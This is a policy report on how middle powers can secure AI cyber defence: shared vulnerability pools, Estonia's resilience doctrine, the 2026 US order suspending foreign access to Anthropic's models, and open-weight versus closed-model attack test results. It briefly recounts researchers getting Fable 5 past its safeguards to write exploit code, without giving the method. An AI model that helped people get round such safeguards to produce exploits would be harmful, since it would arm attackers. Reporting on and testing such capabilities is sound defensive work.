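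In July, American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies also published joint guidance on working with outside researchers who report security flaws (Sivesind (2026), in *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*). By December, middle powers can together use only European supercomputers, ENISA's access to foreign models, and the information their institutes and cyber agencies exchange. No group of middle powers appears to run a joint service that scans common software and issues fixes.

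A further weakness is that Leicht's coalition consists of liberal democracies allied with the West, which leaves out India, despite the size of its identity and payments systems. Devanny and Laudrain (2026), in *Cyber Statecraft and the Middle Ground*, studied India, Brazil and South Africa, which belong to neither the Western nor the authoritarian camp in cyber diplomacy. They advise Western governments to offer such states practical benefits instead of asking them to share values, and to work through bilateral, regional and other small forums. A shared repair service fits that advice, since a state can use a database patch without endorsing another state's foreign policy.

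### Hosts, early sight of flaws, attacks and chips

If a pool builds or rents one model in one country, the host can cut off the other members, who would then depend on a country such as France or Canada instead of the United States. The OECD post proposes giving each member a copy of the weights, which solves this problem but gives thieves more places to steal them from. An open-weight model avoids the risk of theft because its weights are already public. For a large joint project, construction speed may determine where it is built. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a one-year delay would cost an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices.

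Early knowledge of flaws is harder to share fairly. it-daily's *Open-Source Security* argues that sending all repairs through one repository in one jurisdiction would create a single point of failure, and recommends linked centres that follow common rules. Linking works well for published flaws. For example, the Open Source Initiative's *Keeping Europe safe and advancing Open Source* asks ENISA to connect its database with the CVE catalogue. But every extra centre that knows about an unpublished flaw could leak it. A pool could instead give each flaw to one small team, drawn from different members in turn. The team would tell the maintainer first, then send every member the temporary defence at the same time.

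Members' intelligence agencies will also want to see the pool's list of flaws. Britain and Canada plan to pass sensitive reports through an intelligence alliance, and many other potential members run their own hacking operations. The pool can forbid members to use its findings for attack, but nobody can check what an agency does with a flaw it has read about. A member could also withhold the flaws it finds itself. Fixing flaws quickly is a better safeguard than a promise not to exploit them. A civilian agency should also house the pool and record who opens each report.

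How much the United States could harm a pool depends on the pool's purpose. Leicht considers chip controls very easy to impose because the supply runs through one American company, and a joint frontier project would need millions of chips over four years. He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold European chip-making machines in return, which would use up much of its bargaining power. Brookings' more modest design has the same weakness, because Noetra, the Japanese project it would start from, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Brookings suggests that members build up joint stocks of chips, which would give them more time but leave them dependent on American supply.

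A shared defence team could work with a few dozen chips that it already owns, so an export ban would take years to hurt it, but political pressure could work sooner. Brookings describes a draft letter in which the State Department tells partners that joining Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, rules out "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and it is unclear whether the letter was sent, but the wording could also cover an alliance of middle powers. A pool that repairs software Americans also use would be much harder to present as a rival than one that builds a competitor to Claude.

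## The case for stronger institutions before better models

A pool can send every member the same repair on the same day, but each state still has to install it. Some writers conclude that a state's ability to repair, isolate and restore its own systems matters more than which model it can use. Access to Mythos helps a state find flaws, but they remain unfixed if the state can't repair its systems. Being able to isolate and restore systems can also help it survive flaws that no model found in time.

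### What access leaves out

Bulelani Jili of Georgetown University studies how African governments try to gain control over imported technology. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) treats Mythos as a question of institutional capacity as well as access. Jili's earlier research in Kenya, described in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (2026), gives a reason to consider capacity separately from access. Governments across Africa have invested in digital training, rules on storing data domestically and partnerships with technology firms. Jili finds that these projects often rely on foreign infrastructure, money and expertise, so they can deepen the dependence that governments hoped to reduce. By the same reasoning, a contract for Mythos adds to that dependence unless the state has people who can check what the model does, limit it and replace it.

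Jili argues that skilled workers do not change a country's position while foreigners own the platforms and control the data, and calls the belief that training is enough the "skills fix". An agency full of good engineers still can't patch a banking package if only the vendor has the code.

The institutions therefore need legal and practical powers as well as people. Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Sovereignty as Retained Capability* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which the legal scholar Andrii Paziuk lists several. A state may have the legal right to perform a function but be unable to understand the system it uses, control changes to it, intervene when it fails or correct its errors. A government can test this without AI by asking its staff to shut down the login system one night and restart it without the supplier's help.

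### Estonia's six policies

In June, Estonia published a detailed plan along these lines, *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026). It addresses states whose attackers outmatch their defenders, as Estonia's have since a national-scale cyberattack in 2007. Its ten authors include the head of the national cyber security centre and two employees of Nortal, a software company that works for governments and could profit from the advice. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs' summary presents the paper as a contribution to debate, so it is not law.

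The country's formal strategy, *Cyber-conscious Estonia* (2024), envisions digital services that stay just as reliable even when security gets much worse. The new doctrine is less ambitious. It assumes some attacks will succeed, lets less important services degrade, and is meant to keep any single attack from being decisive. That seems realistic, since the Government Office of Estonia's *Cyber threats* rates a successful attack with significant effects as likely within two years.

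The proposal begins with a "minimum viable state", a short list of functions that the law would protect above all others. A function qualifies only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, threaten something like life, public order or financial settlement, and no reduced service would be acceptable.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Population register, national identity, core payments, control of the electricity grid | Minutes |
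| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, most work of large banks | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small firms, local-government back offices | Best effort |

For each function in the top tier, the state would record what it depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it. The state could run the function itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share the supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with the right to audit the supplier and end the contract. None of this needs AI. The difficulty is political, because every ministry will want its own system in the top tier, so the proposal sensibly includes a cap.

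The national trust backbone is the set of services that other systems use to establish who did what: identity, signatures, official registers, data exchange, audit logs and hosting. Raieste and colleagues want all of them, public or private, to meet one demanding standard, so that each hospital or ministry does not have to build its own login. They accept that this gives attackers a more valuable target, but argue that a state has the resources to protect a few services very well. No single compromise should take down more than one layer. That is hard to achieve, because someone who steals an identity may be able to sign documents and read registers without breaking into the signature or register systems.

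Building the backbone takes no AI, but the backbone has to recognise AI agents acting for people. The doctrine would give each agent credentials for one job and revoke them afterwards. Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would let people register a code for such an agent (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). In October, Daily Baltic had reported experts' warnings that the plan could itself create security risks (*Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous*, 2026). Knowing whom an agent acts for does not by itself limit what the agent can do.

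Enforceable baselines are meant to remove the easy ways in, such as default passwords and unpatched software, which even well-funded attackers try first. Every regulated system would need a short list of controls, regardless of its own risk assessment, and top-tier systems would need more. Independent auditors would check the controls. A regulator could suspend an unsafe system or force it onto its fallback, much as an aviation authority grounds aircraft, subject to quick review in court. Baselines need no AI either, and they would have fixed many of the weaknesses involved in the Taiwan intrusion. They also work against AI attackers, since a server that rejects unsigned login tokens does so even when an AI agent sends them. But the power to suspend is credible only where a fallback exists, because suspending a country's only payments switch would cause the outage that the attacker wanted.

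The doctrine relies on AI for lawful defence at machine speed. Defenders would keep a live map of every government system, showing its owner, supplier and exposure. AI would sort security alerts against that map, connect weak signals from different sectors, predict which published flaws attackers will use against the country, and contain minor incidents under rules set in advance. It would also help engineers read and replace undocumented old code. Raieste and colleagues say AI cuts that work from years to months, but cite no evidence. Other parts of the policy need no model. The state would retire systems that nobody owns, and the regulator would cap the number of internet-facing entry points and privileged accounts at each regulated body and lower the cap every year.

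Total cyber defence borrows from the Nordic practice of planning for soldiers, reservists and civil protection together. Estonia already combines civilian and military cyber capacity in this way, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Insights from the exploratory research activity on regions*, a European Commission study. The doctrine would plan for professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens as one workforce. Reservists would provide extra staff in a crisis, and ministries would share the rarest specialists. The policy does not depend on AI, though people who can test AI systems are among the specialists considered too difficult for any country to sustain alone under the doctrine. Jili's warning about training applies here, because when specialists leave for foreign companies, the state has paid for training that benefits defence elsewhere. In response, the doctrine would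 introduce faster security clearances, sabbaticals and an annual public count of departures.

Open communication matters because many attackers want to make a government look incompetent. Public bodies and essential operators would have to disclose a serious incident within 24 hours. Each ministry would have one official channel, advertised before elections, so that citizens could check whether a statement was real. The proposal cites Taiwan, where ministries publish a signed clarification within about an hour of a rumour. None of this requires AI. Quick disclosure could help attackers if it described an unrepaired flaw, but an operator can announce that a login system is down, and which one to use instead, without explaining how the intruders got in.

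### Limiting the harm from a missed flaw

No search finds every flaw, so engineers should design each part of a system as if attackers will one day control it. Five measures matter most for limiting the damage.

When an operator separates its networks, each machine can reach only the few others it needs. Suppose a login server checks citizens' details in a register of 5 million people. With a direct connection to the database, an intruder who takes over the server might copy the whole register in an hour. If the server can look up only one person at a time, and at most 20 a second, copying everything takes 250,000 seconds, or almost three days. Separation mostly helps by giving defenders more time to notice an intruder. The simulated networks in which AISI tested Mythos Preview had no such defenders.

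Privileged accounts can change settings or read everything, so the fewer there are, the better. If 200 people hold one and each has a 1% chance of having the password stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one password is stolen is 87%. With ten people, it is about 10%. Accounts that expire when a job ends reduce the risk further, because a stolen password may no longer work.

Replaceable keys limit what an intruder can do after losing access. A login service confirms who a citizen is by issuing a token, a short message that it signs with a secret key. Other government sites check the signature with a matching public key. Anyone who copies the secret key can impersonate any citizen. A hardware security module, a device that signs messages without revealing the key, makes the key very hard to copy. An intruder on the server can still have the device sign false tokens, but only until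 staff cut the connection. Staff can then replace the keys in hours if the other sites fetch the public key automatically, but if hundreds of sites have it written into their code, each has to change it by hand. The encryption method has to be replaceable too, as Estonia found in 2017, when a chip flaw led it to suspend certificates on some 750,000 identity cards.

Backups help only if intruders can't reach them, so at least one copy should be offline. The operator also has to know which copy predates the attack. Raieste and colleagues propose signing every important register entry and linking it to the one before. One way to link entries is to store in each one a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An intruder could hide the change by recalculating all the later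 fingerprints, unless the operator regularly saves the latest one somewhere else. Practice restorations show how long recovery takes and what is missing from the backup.

Keeping another copy of a state's data abroad protects against physical destruction. After drones struck Amazon data centres in West Asia in March 2026, airports stopped operating and a stock market shut, according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies*. *Data embassies* warns that storing data abroad can create a new dependence, which is a good reason for the state to hold the encryption keys itself.

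Manual fallback keeps the most urgent work going while digital systems are offline. If a country normally has 500,000 logins a day and its offices can check 20,000 people a day in person, they can cover 4% of demand. Officials should decide beforehand whom to serve first, such as people who need medicine. A second digital login, built on different software, can handle far more people. Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope" and want the alternatives used routinely.

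### The same breach twice

Suppose AI agents take over the main login server of a country of 5 million people at two in the morning, using a flaw that nobody else knows about. The flaw and the attackers are the same in both columns below, and all figures are illustrative.

| Time | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agents copy the signing key from a file and can log in as any citizen | The agents can have the device sign false tokens but cannot copy the key |
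| 02:15 | They start copying the register over a direct connection | They query the register at the limit of 20 people a second |
| 02:45 | They find an administrator's password in a script, alter records and delete the online backups | The constant maximum rate sets off an alarm, and an automatic rule disconnects the server |
| 09:00 | Citizens report strange activity, and staff look for someone who can authorise a shutdown | Citizens log in through their banks, and the ministry has announced the incident |
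| Noon | The service goes offline, with no replacement | Staff have replaced the key and cancelled every token issued since 02:00 |
| Day 5 | Engineers are still changing the key at 300 government sites | The main login returns with a tested repair |
| Week 3 | The login returns, with a register rebuilt from a six-week-old copy | Investigators are still reversing fraudulent transactions |

The prepared country still suffered harm. In half an hour the agents read up to 36,000 people's records, or 0.7% of the register, and they may have used false tokens on other sites. The main login also had to stay off until someone repaired the flaw, because a clean copy of the server would have had the same flaw.

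A patient attacker could copy the register in 58 days without triggering this alarm by sending one query a second, hidden among ordinary logins. AI that looks for unusual patterns in the queries might detect this. The second login needs different software because it would also fail if it contained the same faulty component. That makes it expensive, and the doctrine does not estimate the cost of its measures.

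### Can institutions keep up with automated attacks?

The main objection is that institutions work through laws, budgets and annual audits, while AI agents can attack many targets at once within hours. In Daily Baltic's *AI is making cyberattacks easier as Estonia prepares for growing threats* (2026), computer scientist Tanel Tammet says AI makes attackers much faster and lets people with less expertise launch attacks. Raieste and colleagues accept this objection, saying that annual security tests are now too slow and that defence at human pace is no longer enough.

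Advocates of stronger institutions would have people make the decisions before and after an attack. Parliament would set out in advance which systems defenders may disconnect and under what conditions. Software could then act in seconds, and a court could review the action later. Only responses to low-consequence incidents would be fully automatic, because a false alarm might cut off a hospital or freeze payments.

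Even with that limit, automatic responses can cause problems. A system that checks ten million events a day and wrongly reacts to one in a million will make ten mistakes a day. Attackers could also fake signs of an intrusion to make the system shut down a service. Automatic rules should therefore favour steps that staff can quickly undo, such as blocking one account. A person would still have to decide whether to disconnect the payments switch, so someone with that authority has to be on duty at night.

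The reply works better for existing institutions than for those a state has yet to build. *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips* (Teige, 2026) reports that Estonia's auditor general told parliament in November that only 13 of 122 critical information systems could run from outside the country by June, despite government promises. Estonia has had nearly two decades to prepare and a hostile neighbour to motivate it. A middle power starting now should not expect to finish before attackers get their next generation of models. Within weeks, however, it could close unused portals, remove unnecessary privileged accounts and take a backup offline.

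### The AI that institutions still need

A state that puts institutions first can still use AI. Raieste and colleagues write that the strategic asset is the custom systems and connections around a model, not the model itself. This matches Leicht's advice that a state should own its harness. Belli (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness*, also counts interoperability among the foundations of AI sovereignty. Under the doctrine, the state would vet AI tools as strictly as the systems they protect, and provide approved tools so that officials stop using others in secret.

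The paper does not test how well a weaker model would do the work. This gap matters most for finding hidden flaws, because good backups are a poor substitute for finding them if breaches keep happening. A state can list its essential functions, enforce basic controls and rehearse its fallbacks before it chooses any model. Once it automates its defences, it needs at least one model on its own machines, or those defences could stop working if a foreign provider cuts it off.

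## Whether foreign access can be relied on

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals using its two newest models, and within hours the company had switched them off for every customer in the world. The controls lasted only 18 days, but the government kept the power to impose them again.

### From the executive order to the return of service

The White House had been influencing who could use Mythos since the spring. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the White House blocked Anthropic's first plan to expand Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected defenders, from about 50 organisations to 120. The administration cited national security and limited computing power.

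President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary early review. Developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

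Anthropic widened Glasswing the same day. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that Europeans were getting more access just as the US government arranged to get access first. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards and passes security questions to an older model, Opus 4.8.

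The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of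 concern might use the models (the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions qualified, but that the government did not explain how it vetted them. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing.

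### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. America's export regulations let the Commerce Department use such a letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering all foreigners everywhere was unprecedented.

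The regulations also count some transfers inside the United States as exports. Showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, for example, counts as an export to the engineer's home country. Anthropic therefore couldn't comply by blocking foreign internet addresses. It needed to know the nationality and residence status of the person behind each request, and it had no reliable way to check this in real time. Many requests also don't come from someone logging in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* mentions company tools and autonomous agents that send requests on behalf of users, who may be of any nationality.

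A developer that had already verified its users could comply with the next order by cutting off only its foreign users. That would be worse for foreign operators, because a shutdown that also affects American customers creates pressure in Washington to end it.

Lawyers disagree about whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because users receive answers but never the weights. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and has held that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The section that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from specified countries, yet the order applied to everyone. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay finds this argument weak, because the regulations don't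 treat giving a foreigner in America a finished program as releasing its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis more plausible, because a model's answers might be controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for a cyberattack. But Rozenshtein also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

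A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it. Even a strong legal case would not have helped a foreign operator in that time. Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it, and any other American developer facing criminal penalties would probably do the same.

### What a foreign defender lost

Fable 5 was unavailable for almost 19 days. Approved American organisations could regain access to Mythos 5 after 14 days, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to Glasswing's foreign members. The EU agency ENISA had been invited to join the programme but learned in June that access was no longer possible, according to Techzine. It got Mythos 5 in September, at least 81 days after the order.

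The harm to a particular operator would have depended on what it was doing at the time.

| Defensive work | Effect of the June order |
|---|---|
| Deep searches and exploit tests using Mythos 5 | Stopped |
| Tools set to call Fable 5 automatically | Failed until engineers connected another model |
| Searches using the earlier Mythos Preview | Continued for at least some Glasswing members |
| Scans and repairs using Opus 4.8 or another company's public model | Continued |
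| Work on a self-hosted open-weight model | Continued |
| Confirming known flaws, installing repairs, restoring backups | Continued, unless staff relied on the two models |

An operator outside Glasswing lost almost no ability to find flaws, because Fable 5 had already been sending security questions to Opus 4.8. Both models were only three days old, so nobody had built a national defence around them. A cut-off would do more damage after a year of use, once engineers had tuned the harness to one model and stopped practising with others. An operator may also have to validate a substitute and check that its data rules allow the change before moving work to it, as Greenberg Traurig advises. These checks could delay an operator by days if it has never tested a substitute.

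Eighteen days can matter a great deal in an emergency, because attackers now often exploit a flaw within days of its publication. If someone had published a serious flaw in a payments system on 13 June, the operator might have gone through the whole dangerous period without its best model.

### OpenAI and the NSA

Having a second American supplier would not have fully solved the problem. On 26 June, the day Commerce eased its order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were about 20, all approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of writing exploits while using about a third as many output tokens. This made it an obvious substitute for Mythos, but most foreign defenders could not buy it for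 at least several days.

OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and global partners, and said it should not become the default. But it complied, even though no public order required it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The shutdown also affected part of the US government. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports, citing two people, that some NSA analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5. One of the two thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older arrangements. An official quoted by The Economist's defence editor said that the NSA's red teams, which test the agency's own networks by trying to break into them, had access only through Glasswing. The NSA's security testing therefore depended on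 a company programme that another part of the US government could interrupt. A foreign agency has the same weakness and less influence over the decision to restore access.

### A mistake or a lasting power

The more reassuring interpretation is that officials overreacted to a minor report and then corrected themselves. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, recounts that more than 80 cyber security executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. A feud with the Pentagon may have contributed, since the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the defence secretary celebrated the order. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, instead blamed Anthropic, saying it had refused either to fix a grave weakness or to withdraw Fable 5. Either way, the cause would be a dispute with one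 developer, which another developer might avoid.

The June controls may instead have been the first use of a power that Washington intends to keep. In the letter lifting them, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter contained no criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The government then restricted GPT-5.6, which showed that it would intervene without a public dispute. In July CNBC reported that the administration was dictating who could use new models, although a White House official denied that it approves companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

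The White House finished its voluntary framework in August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that foreign governments don't know which models it covers or whether any foreign organisation can be a trusted partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still described it as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The United States does not appear to have published a list of allies whose agencies would keep access in another cut-off.

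The order looks like a mistake, since much weaker models could do what had caused the alarm. But there is stronger evidence that the government's power will last than that the order was a one-off. The government has used this power lightly since July. ENISA has since received models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and other foreign organisations can apply for access. A middle power can reasonably expect access most of the time, but it has no guarantee of keeping it in a crisis.

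Singapore's government has reached a similar view. In May a minister told parliament, "do not assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". After the shutdown Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member, asked how the country would secure access and what lag behind the frontier would be acceptable. The digital ministry replied on 7 July that it expected export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access (MDDI, 2026). It advised being "realistic", making the most of the models that remain available and using several providers. It also said that only a small share of AI work needs frontier models, but it included cyber security in that share. The answer is therefore less reassuring for an identity or payments operator than for most businesses. The ministry gave no figure for an acceptable lag.

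The main new export rule since July is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. It restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. A state on that list now needs US permission to expand the computing cluster it would fall back on if the US cut off its access to a hosted model.

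### Four futures for a state that loses access

How much harm losing access to foreign AI would do depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), describes four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives. The last column of the table below applies these scenarios to an operator that loses its foreign model.

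| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Position after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | No good substitute, and the gap grows every month |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | No equal substitute, but an older copy of the best model stays useful |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | A good substitute exists, but the operator must keep replacing it |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | A good substitute exists and lasts for years |

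In cyber security, late 2026 looks most like the Transform or Die scenario, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests within about five months. But the premium would grow if American companies kept their best systems private or Chinese companies stopped publishing weights. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect the US government to restrict access most aggressively in the Chokepoint World scenario, where national security agencies would push to limit who gets models far more capable than Mythos.

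### What could make access firmer

Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend supply-chain leverage, or controlling something that American AI companies need. They think this is useful in almost every future, and most useful in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Forethought, a research group, suggests that allied democracies help the United States compete with China in return for continued access. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, recommends that states specialise in sectors needed to turn AI progress into real-world effects. Tiong proposes that Singapore trade on its data-centre expertise, according to The Online Citizen's *Kenneth Tiong warns ESR omits critical frontier AI access risk facing Singapore* (2026).

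Leverage did not protect countries from the June order, which covered the Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, along with everyone else. European leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI says they did not discuss the order. Leverage should work better against a deliberate policy of excluding allies than against a letter sent on a Friday evening, because officials would have time to consider the consequences. It also takes a long time to build. Taiwan, for example, began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s.

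Leverage is most valuable in Chokepoint World, where nothing can replace access, but Washington would also have the most reason to refuse access there. In Tiered Access, a state could use it to secure a place among the favoured users. In the other two scenarios, a state could do without the best model and would be wiser to bargain for something else. Singapore's bargaining position is weak in all four scenarios, because its data centres need American chips that now require a licence.

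Using several suppliers protects a state against trouble with one company but much less against a change in American policy. If each of two American developers had a 10% chance of cutting off foreign users in a given year, and those risks were independent, the chance of losing both that year would be 1%. If half of each risk came from government orders covering both companies, the chance would be about 5%. A second supplier therefore helps most if it is outside the United States or if the state runs the supplier's model itself. That works well in Transform or Die and Adopt for Advantage, but not where all the good models are American.

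Contracts can make switching easier. Spencer Fane says that the June suspension was longer than the brief outages for which customers usually get a refund, but too short to justify ending the contract. It advises customers to add contract terms that cover government action, including help with moving to another model and prompt notice of any threatened order. Notice would have helped little in June, when Anthropic itself had less than 90 minutes. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there. A lawsuit could eventually restore access, but a payments operator would need a working substitute until then.

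Hosting the weights inside the country, as Grimm proposes, gives stronger protection. Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold a copy and hand it over if the developer stopped service. Export controls could block either arrangement. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for such controls because they are the technology itself, so sending them abroad is much more clearly an export than answering questions over the internet. Commerce has formally cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have controlled weights, but it could still stop a transfer overnight with another letter.

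If a US order cut off access to a model, the same order could forbid an escrow agent in the United States from releasing its copy of the weights. The weights would therefore have to be abroad already, with permission for their release granted in advance, and the state would need chips ready to run them. The contract should also tie release to something easy to verify, such as five days without service, so that the parties don't spend the emergency arguing about the cause.

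A stored copy of the best model would be most useful in the Tiered Access scenario, where it would go out of date slowly and no cheap model would be as good. In Chokepoint World it would soon be out of date, and the US government would be unlikely to allow its export. In the other two scenarios, a state can download an open-weight model that is almost as good without anyone's permission.

Treaty terms could directly address what went wrong in June. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement, so the United States could agree to license named foreign agencies and infrastructure operators in advance. It could also promise them a notice period and let them finish emergency work in progress. Britain's AI defence partnership with Washington might be a suitable place for such terms. The June executive order cannot provide them because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against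 the US government.

Congressional approval would make these promises harder for a later president to abandon, though Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security. The terms would be most useful in Tiered Access, where access is valuable and slow progress leaves time to negotiate. They would be easiest to obtain in the two scenarios with a small premium, because Washington would give up little. In Chokepoint World, Washington would probably use the exception to override the promises, unless the ally also had something that America could not do without.

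## How much protection a second-best model gives up

An operator that loses its foreign model, or never had one, can run an open-weight model on its own machines. In tests during 2026, the best open-weight models attacked systems about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is only a rough guide to what a defender would lose, because the newest closed models can be far ahead even when the lag is short, and few researchers have measured how well open-weight models fix flaws.

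### Attack tests from July to December

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in July. It gave each model 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or attacking weak cryptography, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest would normally need someone with at least ten years in the field. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

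AISI also ran both open-weight models in The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so its average result matched that of Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. From these results AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

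The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included a test, ExploitBench, on which the best closed model was much further ahead. Each model receives 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch for each. It earns credit for how far it takes each exploit, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. Mythos Preview, only two months older than GLM-5.2, earned more than twice as much credit as GLM-5.2 did.

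Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but did far worse than the top American models. The gap in The Last Ones is wider than the average number of steps completed suggests, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out.

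Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, ran K3 on its own servers. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model had done by the end of 2025. On the hardest tests, which require finding new flaws in real software, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

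In October, Barry compared open and closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that this put it between GPT-5.4, released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with 162. They advise caution because some models' scores come from only a few tests.

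AISI's December comparison, which Faisal describes in detail, used three harder networks and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a model about four and a half months older. The first network had antivirus software on every machine and no weak login methods. K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. In the second, the attacker started outside the network without a password, and K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts while Mythos 5 never did. The designers of the third, Zero Energy, had planted no route in and knew of none, and both models failed all 12 attempts. The samples are small, so a model that could break into Zero Energy one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 12.

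A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two newer OpenAI models broke into the same network in every completed run. The table below compares open-weight models with the best closed models on the same tests. The average ExploitBench score for the top American models comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

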